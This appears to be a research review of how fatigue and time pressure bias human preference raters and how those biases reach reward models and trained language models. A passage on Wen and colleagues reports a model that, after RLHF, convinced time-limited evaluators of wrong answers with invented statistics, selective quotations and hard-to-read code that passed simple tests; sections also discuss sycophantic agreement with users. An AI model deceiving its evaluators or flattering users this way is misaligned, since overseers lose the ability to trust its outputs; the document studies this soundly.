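Suppose a rater compares two answers of equal quality, and the rater's running total of evidence starts at 0.3 in favour of the longer one. With thresholds at 2, the total has to move 1.7 to reach a choice of the longer answer and 2.3 to reach a choice of the shorter. The chance of choosing the longer answer is (a + z)/(2a), where a is the threshold and z is the starting point, which gives 57.5%. If hurry lowers the thresholds to 1, the distances shrink to 0.7 and 1.3, and the chance rises to 65%. The initial bias is the same, but the rater gathers less evidence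 that could offset it before choosing.

When one answer really is better, the chance of choosing it depends on drift as well. In *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, Moehlis, Brown and colleagues derive a general result that, for unit noise, gives

P(better option chosen) = (1 − e^(−2μ(a + z))) / (1 − e^(−4aμ))

where z is negative if the rater leans towards the worse option. With a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a rater who leans towards longer answers is right 84% of the time when the longer answer is better, but only 58% of the time when the shorter one is. At a threshold of 2, the figures are 92% and 83%. With a smaller drift of 0.2, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the chance of choosing a better but shorter answer from 62% to 44%, so most raters like this one would get it wrong.

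In the rater formula from the first section, hurry therefore lowers sensitivity (k). It also raises side bias (b) if the rater leans towards one side of the screen, or cue weight (w) if the rater leans towards a feature such as length.

Leaning can be sensible for the rater. Moehlis and colleagues show that if one option is more often right, a rater reaches a given accuracy fastest by starting nearer to that option. With a drift of 0.5, a lean of 0.3 is ideal for someone who has learned that the longer answer is better in 57% of comparisons. It saves time without reducing overall accuracy. But this rater will choose the longer answer 60% of the time at a threshold of 2 and 66% at a threshold of 1, so the dataset overstates how often longer answers are better.

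This argument assumes that the rater notices length first and judges quality afterwards. If length counts as further evidence throughout the comparison, a lower threshold weakens the pulls of length and quality equally. In the first section's example, halving only the pull of quality reduced the chance of a correct choice to 38%, but halving both would give 56%. Knowing what raters look at first therefore helps predict the effect of hurry.

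### Sharing money in two seconds

Chen and Krajbich (2018) tested whether time pressure strengthens people's leanings. They had 102 people make 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger, such as whether to keep 95 and give 18 or keep 85 and give 21. In some rounds people had to answer within two seconds, in others they had to look at the options for ten seconds before answering, and in the rest they could take as long as they liked.

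Under the two-second limit, selfish people became more selfish and generous people more generous. If people had no initial lean towards either option, time pressure should have pushed everyone's choices towards 50:50. Making people wait had roughly the opposite effect to hurrying them, although this was clear only for the selfish. The researchers then estimated each person's starting point from the untimed choices alone. People who started nearer to the selfish option tended to become more selfish when hurried.

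The lean may arise because people begin by checking which option pays them more, as Chen and Krajbich suggest. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* also attributes the effects of time pressure to what people attend to. Time pressure reduced the share of generous choices from 41% to 37% in its first experiment, but two further experiments did not reproduce this drop, which suggests that hurry does not make everyone more selfish.

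Hurry doesn't always make people impulsive, either. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, describes a study by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure weakened people's bias towards immediate payments. They seemed to pay more attention to the size of the payments than to their timing. A hurried rater might likewise give more weight to whatever is easiest to take in, which for two long answers is probably their length and layout.

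### What people skip

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) tracked what students looked at to see how people save time. Sixteen students chose from sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. Boxes on the screen hid the payoffs and their probabilities, and each box opened only while the student held the mouse pointer over it.

Without a time limit, the students opened 35 boxes per choice on average. With a 15-second limit, they opened about 17 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most probable outcome. They also seemed a little more likely to compare all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, instead of studying one gamble at a time.

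The researchers scored accuracy from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for always choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff. The time limit lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.48, but nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session. In another experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They read faster and opened fewer boxes, but did not clearly change their method and were no less accurate overall. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then skip less important information, and change their method only if they still don't have enough time. With so few students, this order is only a reasonable hypothesis.

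Changing method can be a good idea when time is very short, because a quick look at every option can work better than a careful look at only some of them. Payne and colleagues also simulated ten ways of choosing, each with a limited number of mental steps. Weighing every feature of every option was the most accurate method when steps were unlimited. Under the tightest limit, its score fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one kind of problem, because the steps ran out before it had reached all the options. A method that started with the most important feature and eliminated the options that did poorly on it fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

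But in these experiments the most important information was as easy to find as any other. The students could open a box to see which outcome was most probable. In the lease example, correctness matters most, but it is hidden. Hurried raters may know this and still compare the answers on something else, because they don't have time to check which is correct.

### Time limits that did little harm

Search companies also pay people to judge text, and time limits have had a surprisingly mild effect on that work. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) found in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that people could be given less time to judge each document with no loss of quality, and that time limits even improved the judgments. Quality was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

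*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, describes the four experiments behind this result. Online workers in the United States and India read one document at a time and rated its relevance to a search topic. The researchers compared these ratings with an earlier set by other assessors, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

With no time limit, half of the American workers' judgments took 13 seconds or less. The best judgments took between about 5 and 25 seconds. In the second experiment, each worker judged documents that disappeared after 30, 15, 7 and finally 3 seconds. Agreement among the Americans was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. Among the Indians it was 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35 at the same limits. Workers were still learning the task when they saw the 30-second documents, which probably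 lowered agreement at that limit. When the limit stayed the same throughout, agreement averaged 0.50 with 15 seconds and 0.48 with 30, about the same as with no limit.

The last experiment divided a fixed 150 seconds per document among anywhere from 25 workers with six seconds each to three workers with 50 seconds each. Agreement peaked at 0.61 for five Americans with 30 seconds each, and at 0.53 for six Indians with 25 seconds each. When the number of workers was fixed at three, quality rose with the time each worker had, up to about 30 seconds, and then levelled off.

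Some of the improvement may have come from making the fastest workers slow down, so it doesn't show that hurry helps. In the last experiment, workers could not move on until the time was up, which made the 30 seconds a minimum as well as a maximum. In the first experiment, about a fifth of the American judgments had taken five seconds or less.

The limits were also long enough for many of the documents. Workers could often recognise a document's subject without reading all of it, whereas someone judging a chatbot's answer may need to spot a single wrong number. Agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and Maddalena suggests that time limits may suit general topics better.

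These results are compatible with the harm that Chen and Krajbich found. A time limit does little harm if it only removes spare time, as in the 25-second gambles and the 15-second documents, but if it cuts into the time people need to gather evidence, they rely more on whatever they noticed or expected first. The point at which a limit becomes harmful depends on the task, so the 30-second figure for search results cannot be used to set the limit for comparing two long answers.

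### When the decisive sentence comes late

Researchers developed the drift-diffusion model for quick choices, and it fits comparisons of long texts less well, partly because reading takes most of the time. Suppose a rater spends 200 seconds reading two answers and 20 seconds deciding between them. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would cut the deciding time to about six seconds, but it would shorten the total by only 6% and lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. To save 40 seconds, the rater would have to read less.

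The usual model treats the time people take to absorb the options as a separate delay before they begin to weigh the evidence. Sawarni and colleagues note that this delay may depend on the text. But when raters compare two long answers, they gather evidence as they read, so skipping a paragraph also means missing any evidence in it.

The formulas also assume a constant drift during each choice, as Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, make explicit. In the lease example, the evidence arrives unevenly. The polished answer looks better and better until the rater checks the notice period, and then the verdict turns round. Suppose that for the first two units of time the drift is 0.5 towards the wrong answer, and that after the check it is 2 towards the right one. If the rater has to answer at a set moment, the chance of choosing correctly is:

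| Moment of answering | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 unit, before the check | 31% |
| 2 units, just before the check | 24% |
| 3 units, after the check has begun | 72% |
| 4 units | 93% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a little extra time can make a rater's judgment worse if the rater spends it reading more polished prose. They also illustrate why many raters would make the same mistake if the deadline came before the check.

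A deadline can also create a side bias. With two 400-word answers and a three-minute limit, as in the earlier calculation, a rater who reads from left to right never reaches the last 80 words of the right-hand answer. If a serious error is equally likely to be anywhere in that answer, the rater has a one-in-five chance of never reading it, but would always read the same error in the left-hand answer. Randomising the positions would stop this from systematically favouring one answer, but would not correct the individual labels.

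Krajbich notes that even for short choices, researchers disagree about whether people lower their thresholds as time passes. A deadline also makes the model harder to test. Chen and Krajbich fitted it only to the untimed choices because time limits had distorted the response times in the others too much. Response times recorded in projects with strict limits may be distorted in the same way.

### Deadlines, pay per task and self-chosen haste

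A deadline mainly affects comparisons that take longer than it allows. These may be comparisons between long answers, between answers of similar quality, or between answers with hidden errors, so a dataset can contain many sound labels for short answers and poor ones for long answers.

Bogacz and colleagues distinguish choices people make when ready from choices they must make at a set time. People need more time to reach the same accuracy when the time is set. With a drift of 0.5, a person who answers when ready is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average. A person who must always answer at 3.05 units is right only 81% of the time and would need about 5.6 units to reach 88%. People who answer when ready can stop early if the evidence is clear and continue if it isn't. An ordinary deadline falls between the two cases because it allows early answers but not late ones.

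Pay per task sets no single cut-off, but every extra minute lowers the rater's hourly earnings, even on a short comparison. *When time is money* (1996) examined this kind of pressure in simulations and in two experiments where delay reduced the payoff. In the simulations, choosing the option that was best on the most important feature and ignoring the other features worked well. The participants in the experiments generally adapted to the cost of delay, but when time was costly, they earned less on average if their goal was accuracy than if it was to save effort.

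A rater who is told to be accurate but paid per task faces much the same conflict. Bogacz and colleagues' analysis implies that if only correct choices earned money, the rater would have a best threshold, high enough to avoid too many errors. But when every completed label earns the same amount, the rater makes the most money by choosing at once, unless someone checks the work.

Some people hurry even without a deadline. Wang and Zaman gave their polls to 42 students, supervised by a researcher, and to 164 unsupervised workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers averaged 2.1 seconds per choice and the students 3.2. The workers chose the less popular item in a pair 30% of the time, compared with 21% for the students. Random choices would give 50%. Both groups had to pass checks that they could recognise the items. The workers may simply have had more varied tastes, but Wang and Zaman think they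 were less engaged. If a rater with a five-minute limit answers in 40 seconds, the limit probably isn't causing the hurry, and extending it to ten minutes is unlikely to change the label.

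## Which biases are tired or hurried raters likely to add?

Hurried people rely more on what they notice first, so raters on a deadline are likely to give more weight to features of an answer that are visible early. They can see length and layout before reading a word. Tone, and whether the answer agrees with the user, usually come through in the opening sentences. A factual error may appear only near the end, and the rater may have to look something up to recognise it. Studies of preference data have found that several of these features influence choices, but we can still only infer which influences grow with fatigue or hurry.

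### Length and formatting

People who compare AI answers tend to choose the longer one. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, found that its human evaluators slightly preferred longer answers. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because some very long answers contained gibberish. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also found that people preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

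Raters who prefer longer answers aren't necessarily biased, because longer answers may be better. *JudgmentBench* tried to separate length from quality. Its 51 lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality, and the better documents were usually longer. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time. The researchers then rewrote weaker documents to reverse which one in the pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The researchers estimated that length was associated with 11 of the 17 percentage points by which the lawyers had beaten chance, or about 66%. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. The researchers also warn that length can reflect real legal quality, such as attention to unusual cases.

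The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on a comparison, but their median was 1.92 minutes. *JudgmentBench* suggests that this speed may partly come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document, but it didn't test this by giving the lawyers different time limits. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that raters take more time over longer texts, with a median correlation of 0.47 for individual raters, but notes that they may also skim or skip parts.

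Tiredness could also bias raters against long answers. A long answer takes effort to read, and a rater who is paid per task earns nothing extra for reading it. Raters may therefore find an answer of the same length more tedious in their sixth hour of work than in their first.

The evidence on formatting is weaker. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that emoji and formatting may influence votes and that some users may not read both answers, but it does not estimate the size of these possible biases. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Their judgments also drifted over three rounds, but many things besides fatigue could explain that. A hurried rater may have a good reason to like headings and lists, because they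 make information quicker to find.

### Confident tone

The clearest evidence on tone is still the main experiment by Hosking and colleagues. They instructed several models to answer in an ordinary, cautious or authoritative style. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for seven kinds of error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
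|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. The researchers concede that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased, but the gap between their ratings and the crowdworkers' is large.

Hurry may have contributed. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers. Their median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for all seven kinds of error. There was no slower group for comparison, so we can't tell how many more errors workers would have found with extra time.

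Later work has not settled this. *Plausibility as Failure* found that fluency and apparent completeness helped errors go unnoticed, and *compar:IA* still lists confident tone only as a possible bias. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, but this is practical guidance, not the result of a timed experiment.

### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often go along with a user's mistakes. One explanation for this tendency, known as sycophancy, is that raters reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was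 consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthful answers.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers read messages from users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. They chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed with it persuasively. Most preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had no internet access, which limited their checking much as a deadline does, but the experiment did not vary how much time they had.

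*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, has since narrowed this explanation. It separated warranted agreement with the user's claim from unwarranted agreement. A language model graded the answers and matched people's judgments in about 92% of test cases. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its annotators from five countries.

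Raters often favoured agreement most where it was appropriate. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, chosen answers were more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

One possible reason is that an agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena flatters the person who votes on it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, but those users were also judging answers addressed to them. Paid raters often judge answers to someone else's prompt, so flattery may influence them less.

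Hurry could strengthen the bias towards answers that agree with the user, because a rater can see agreement at once but needs time to check whether the user is right. A hurried rater might instead rely on their own opinion and reject answers that agree with a user they think is wrong. Nobody has tested either prediction, or the idea that distressed raters favour validating answers.

### Screen position and "about the same"

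The best evidence on screen position comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 people each compared ten pairs of answers. The text stayed blurred except under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what each person read. Raters showed no overall tendency to choose the first or the second answer. With almost 3,000 judgments, the study would very probably have detected a lean of three percentage points. However, raters who favoured opposite sides could have cancelled each other out, and ten comparisons are far fewer than a rater makes in a shift.

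The recordings also show that raters skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since raters who all skip the last paragraph can easily agree on an answer with a serious error in it.

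A deadline could make raters skip more of one answer than the other. If they read the left-hand answer first and run out of time before they reach the errors at the end of the right-hand one, this favours the right-hand answer. But some raters may find the left-hand answer good enough and choose it without reading the other properly. It is not known which happens more often.

Some rating scales have a middle option, such as "about the same", for raters who see no clear difference. Lambert notes that allowing ties changes the data. Raters may choose the middle option to avoid a hard comparison, but nobody appears to have measured how often they do this or whether they do it more when tired.

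The rater formula needs one addition to cover ties. Let x be the sum inside its brackets, k·Δr + b + w·Δc, and suppose a rater answers "about the same" whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than t. Leaving lapses aside,

P(about the same) = σ(t − x) − σ(−t − x)

With no side bias or shortcut cue, a rater with sensitivity k = 2 and t = 0.5 calls 11% of pairs a tie when the quality difference is 1. If k falls to 1, the share rises to 20%, even though the rater is no more inclined to avoid a decision. If the rater also becomes more willing to call a tie, so that t rises to 1, the share reaches 38%.

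A deadline might lead raters to mark fewer ties. In the drift-diffusion model, a hurried rater chooses as soon as the evidence slightly favors one answer, possibly before noticing that the answers are close.

Removing the middle option doesn't solve the problem because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a forced choice can hide real uncertainty. The rater may choose "slightly better" instead. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent when the comparisons were shown again that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" choices.

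### Missed errors and time limits

Shortcuts matter most when they lead raters to choose an answer with a serious error. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were longer but tended to score worse on the criteria most important for safety. This was true whether the case descriptions were short or long, although answers to long ones contained far more failures.

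In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how many of a model's errors people caught within a time limit, before and after RLHF training. In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

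| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on untimed human judgments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

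After training, the evaluators approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read, and even the faulty ones could pass the few simple tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct outputs instead, approval of wrong ones rose much less.

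The time limits clearly restricted checking. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take over 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an evaluator with three minutes could read about a fifth of one. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain why the error rate rose. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort the second time. They used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers' average time rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

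The study documents a model that learned to convince people its wrong answers were right when they couldn't check everything. It doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, which would require giving some people three minutes and others thirty to check the same outputs. The training rewards also didn't come from people working to a deadline, as the table's first column indicates.

The training setup may have exaggerated the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. The original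 study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work did not have the whole passage either.

Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model and the full passages to repeat the training that used Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They did not repeat the other two kinds of training or the tests with human evaluators. The original measurements are therefore good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can fool people with little time, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

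*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined how the length of an AI's answer affects people's ability to find errors in it. Participants received 15 critical-thinking questions along with a language model's output, and they generally followed its suggestions. Longer outputs took longer to read, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from those of reading time, fatigue or fading attention.

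### One buried error and less and less time

The lease example can show how these biases combine. Answer A gives the correct notice period in 40 words. Answer B is 400 polished words long and gives the wrong period about 300 words in. At 240 words a minute, A takes 10 seconds to read and B takes 100.

In the rater formula, let the quality difference be 1 in favour of A and the length difference be −1, because A is shorter. With no lapses or side bias, the chance of choosing A is σ(k − w). A rater with four minutes has time to open the lease, so k is 3. With two minutes, the rater sees that the answers disagree but has only general knowledge to decide between them, so k is 1. With one minute or less, the rater never reaches the error, so k is 0. The last three columns make different assumptions about the cue weight w.

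| Time for the pair | How far the rater gets | w stays at 1 | w rises from 1 to 2 | w falls from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Both answers and the lease | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 minutes | Both answers | 50% | 44% | 62% |
| 1 minute | A and half of B | 27% | 18% | 62% |
| 30 seconds | A and a fifth of B | 27% | 12% | 73% |

The percentages are the chance of choosing A, and all the inputs are invented. In the middle rows, where w rises it is 1.25 and then 1.5, and where it falls it is 0.5 and then −0.5.

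In the third column, the rater's preference for length is no stronger at 30 seconds than at four minutes, but the rater chooses the wrong answer far more often. A developer who saw long answers win more often under a deadline might conclude that time pressure had strengthened raters' preference for length, when the raters had only stopped finding errors.

The last column represents a rater who comes to dislike long answers. At 30 seconds, this rater chooses correctly 73% of the time without having seen the error. If the long answer were the correct one, the same rater would choose correctly only 27% of the time. A set of check items in which the short answer is always right would not reveal this bias.

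### Predictions for tired and hurried raters

None of the predictions below has direct support, which would require an experiment that varied fatigue or time among people comparing AI answers and measured the bias. Indirect support comes from other tasks, or from AI evaluations that didn't vary either. Theoretical support means only that the prediction follows from the formulas or from plausible reasoning. Opposite predictions can both be right for different raters, in which case the average bias over a dataset might barely change.

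| Condition | Error term expected to move | Predicted bias | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to read or check | Sensitivity (k) falls | More choices of answers with hidden errors | Indirect: time limits reduced accuracy in some choices between gambles, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed many errors |
| Deadline, with length or layout noticed first | Cue weight (w) rises | Longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often | Indirect: a two-second limit strengthened people's existing leanings when they divided money |
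| Long session or pay per task, with long answers | Cue weight (w) falls, perhaps below zero | Shorter answers win more often | Theoretical |
| Low alertness or hurry, with a confident answer | Cue weight (w) for tone rises | Raters miss more errors in confident answers | Indirect: Hosking and colleagues measured the effect of tone, and some people relied more on stereotypes at their less alert hours |
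| Hurry, with a mistaken user | Cue weight (w) for agreement rises | Answers that agree with the user win more often | Theoretical |
| Hurry, with a rater who disagrees with the user | Cue weight (w) for agreement falls | Answers that contradict the user win more often | Theoretical |
| Deadline, with the left-hand answer read first | Side bias (b) moves either way | Right-hand errors go unnoticed, or the left-hand answer wins by default | Theoretical |
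| Long session | Lapse rate (ε) rises | More choices that ignore the content | Indirect: lapses rose slightly in the number-judging task |
| Long session, with a tie option | Sensitivity (k) falls and the range for ties (t) widens | More "about the same" answers | Theoretical, and tired Swedish nurses showed no clear drift towards their usual rating |
| Deadline, with a tie option | The decision threshold (a) falls, which lowers k | Fewer "about the same" answers | Theoretical |
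| Long run of sound answers | Willingness to report an error falls, which the rater formula does not include | Raters miss more of the rare serious errors | Indirect: people became more reluctant to report signals in vigilance tests and, probably, in breast screening |

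## Do these errors average out, or does the trained model learn them?

If tired or hurried raters do make these errors, we can calculate how each would affect a reward model. Random errors mostly weaken what the model learns. The model can learn something false from errors that many raters share, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this.

### What each error does to a fitted reward

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 2 points, and many raters compare the two. According to the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of them choose A. Training runs this calculation in reverse and turns p, the share who chose A, into a difference in score:

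fitted difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the raters make no errors, this gives the true value of 2. The table shows what happens when they do make errors, using the rater formula from the first section with k = 1 for an attentive rater.

| What the raters do | Share choosing A | Fitted difference (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 88% | 2.00 |
| Lapse rate of 0.2 | 80% | 1.42 |
| Sensitivity halved | 73% | 1.00 |
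| Side bias of b = 1, positions randomised | 84% | 1.67 |
| Shared pull of 1.5 towards the longer answer, A is longer | 97% | 3.50 |
| Shared pull of 1.5 towards the longer answer, A is shorter | 62% | 0.50 |
| Shared pull of 2.5 towards the longer answer, A is shorter | 38% | −0.50 |

Lapses, lower sensitivity and side bias all shrink A's lead but don't eliminate it. Side bias behaves like random error here only because the positions are random. A wins 95% of the time when it is on the favoured side and 73% when it is on the other, for an average of 84%.

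Even random errors don't average out completely. If raters choose at random in 20% of comparisons (a lapse rate of 0.2) and one answer is 2 points worse than answer A, the fitted difference settles on 1.42 as more labels are collected. Lapses also compress large differences more than small ones. At this lapse rate, even a perfect answer loses 10% of its comparisons, so no fitted difference can exceed 2.2. An answer 4 points worse than A has a fitted difference of 2.05, so it looks only slightly worse than the answer that is 2 points worse.

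If raters share a bias towards longer responses, it shifts the score in one direction and can reverse the responses' ranking. Collecting more labels only reduces the sampling error around the wrong value, from about five percentage points with 100 labels to about half a point with 10,000.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that choices show how raters' biases differ, but not how much bias all the raters share. If everyone favours long answers equally, the data look the same as they would if long answers were better. They also prove that only the shared bias can enter the trained model, because the model is not given the rater's identity. If half of the raters lean towards long answers by 1.5 and half lean away by the same amount, the fitted difference between two answers is 1.37 whichever is longer, so the two biases together act like random error.

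### Random errors that fall unevenly

Raters probably lapse and guess most often on long or difficult comparisons, because those are the ones they cut short under a deadline. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, although some of that is probably honest disagreement. *CleanRM* (2026) also argues that the error rate varies between comparisons.

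If rater errors shrank every difference in reward between responses by the same proportion, a developer could partly compensate for them. In the last step of training, developers usually impose a KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from the original model. If every fitted difference were half its true size, halving this penalty would in theory produce the same trained model as using the true differences with the full penalty. But no single penalty can correct differences that have shrunk by different proportions.

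Suppose raters lapse on 5% of short comparisons and 40% of long ones. A true reward difference of 2 then becomes 1.83 for short comparisons but only 0.99 for long ones, so the reward model learns about half as strong a preference where careful judgment was hardest.

This can reverse a ranking even though no rater favours the wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer should score 2 points more than an incorrect one, and a polite answer 1.2 points more than a curt one. Raters judge correctness mainly in long comparisons, where they lapse 40% of the time, and politeness mainly in short ones, where they lapse 5% of the time. The fitted differences are 0.99 points for correctness and 1.13 for politeness, so a reward model that adds them will score a polite wrong answer above a curt correct one.

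Uneven errors can also be harder to filter out. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. Some errors were uniformly random, while others fell on particular kinds of pair, such as two very similar movements. A leading method for removing random errors did significantly worse under some of the uneven patterns, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. But in a walking task, one uneven pattern was easier to handle than uniformly random errors.

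### A small shift shared by many raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how an error shared among raters could reach the finished model. They call a lasting, systematic change in a rater's condition a "rater state shift". If the shift changes the recorded labels, it becomes a "rater state confound". "Rater state bias" is the part of that distortion that remains in the preferences the reward model learns.

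Let p₀ be the chance that an unaffected rater chooses answer A, f the share of labels that raters give in the altered state, and δ the change in their chance of choosing A. The share of all labels that favour A is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If 20% of the labels come from affected raters, and those raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the overall share choosing A rises by 3 points. For two equally good answers, that moves the share from 50% to 53% and the fitted reward difference from 0 to 0.12.

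The last step of training can greatly amplify this small difference. For an ideally trained model, the odds of producing A instead of B change by a factor of exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the change in the reward difference and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, the factor is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If A and B were the only possible answers and equally likely at first, the model would then produce A 77% of the time. With a stronger penalty of λ = 0.5, it would produce A 56% of the time.

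Training magnifies real differences in quality in the same way. At λ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 150, so a bias of 0.12 toward a clearly worse answer can't outweigh it. The bias mainly matters between answers with nearly equal scores, such as two correct answers that differ in length or warmth. But if raters have missed an error, the wrong answer may score nearly as high as the right one, and a small bias can then determine which one the model favors.

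Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider raters who share a vendor, a schedule or a deadline, and whose errors are therefore correlated. They use a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in a group, and ρ measures how similar the labels within a group are, from 0 for independent raters to 1 for identical ones. If each group has 200 raters, ρ is 0.1 and each rater gives one label, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters would provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

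This correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to notice without making it larger. The typical sampling error in a 50% share is about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters, but about 7 points with the equivalent of 48, which is more than twice the size of the shift.

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has tested Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal that distressed raters reward immediate, unconditional validation, and nobody has measured f, δ or ρ for tired or hurried preference raters.

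### What happens when researchers add errors to labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested the effect of random errors by corrupting labels on purpose. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, so they knew which labels were wrong. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained a small language model on the result using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that does not train a separate reward model.

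They then measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often its answers beat the original model's. With fewer than 30% of the labels wrong, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%. Three kinds of error had similar effects, but none consistently favoured one type of answer.

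Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observed this shrinkage in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, which is equivalent to a lapse rate of 0.6 and would shrink a true difference of 2 to 0.63. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The 79% is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the best accuracy were 70%, random guessing would keep 71% of it.

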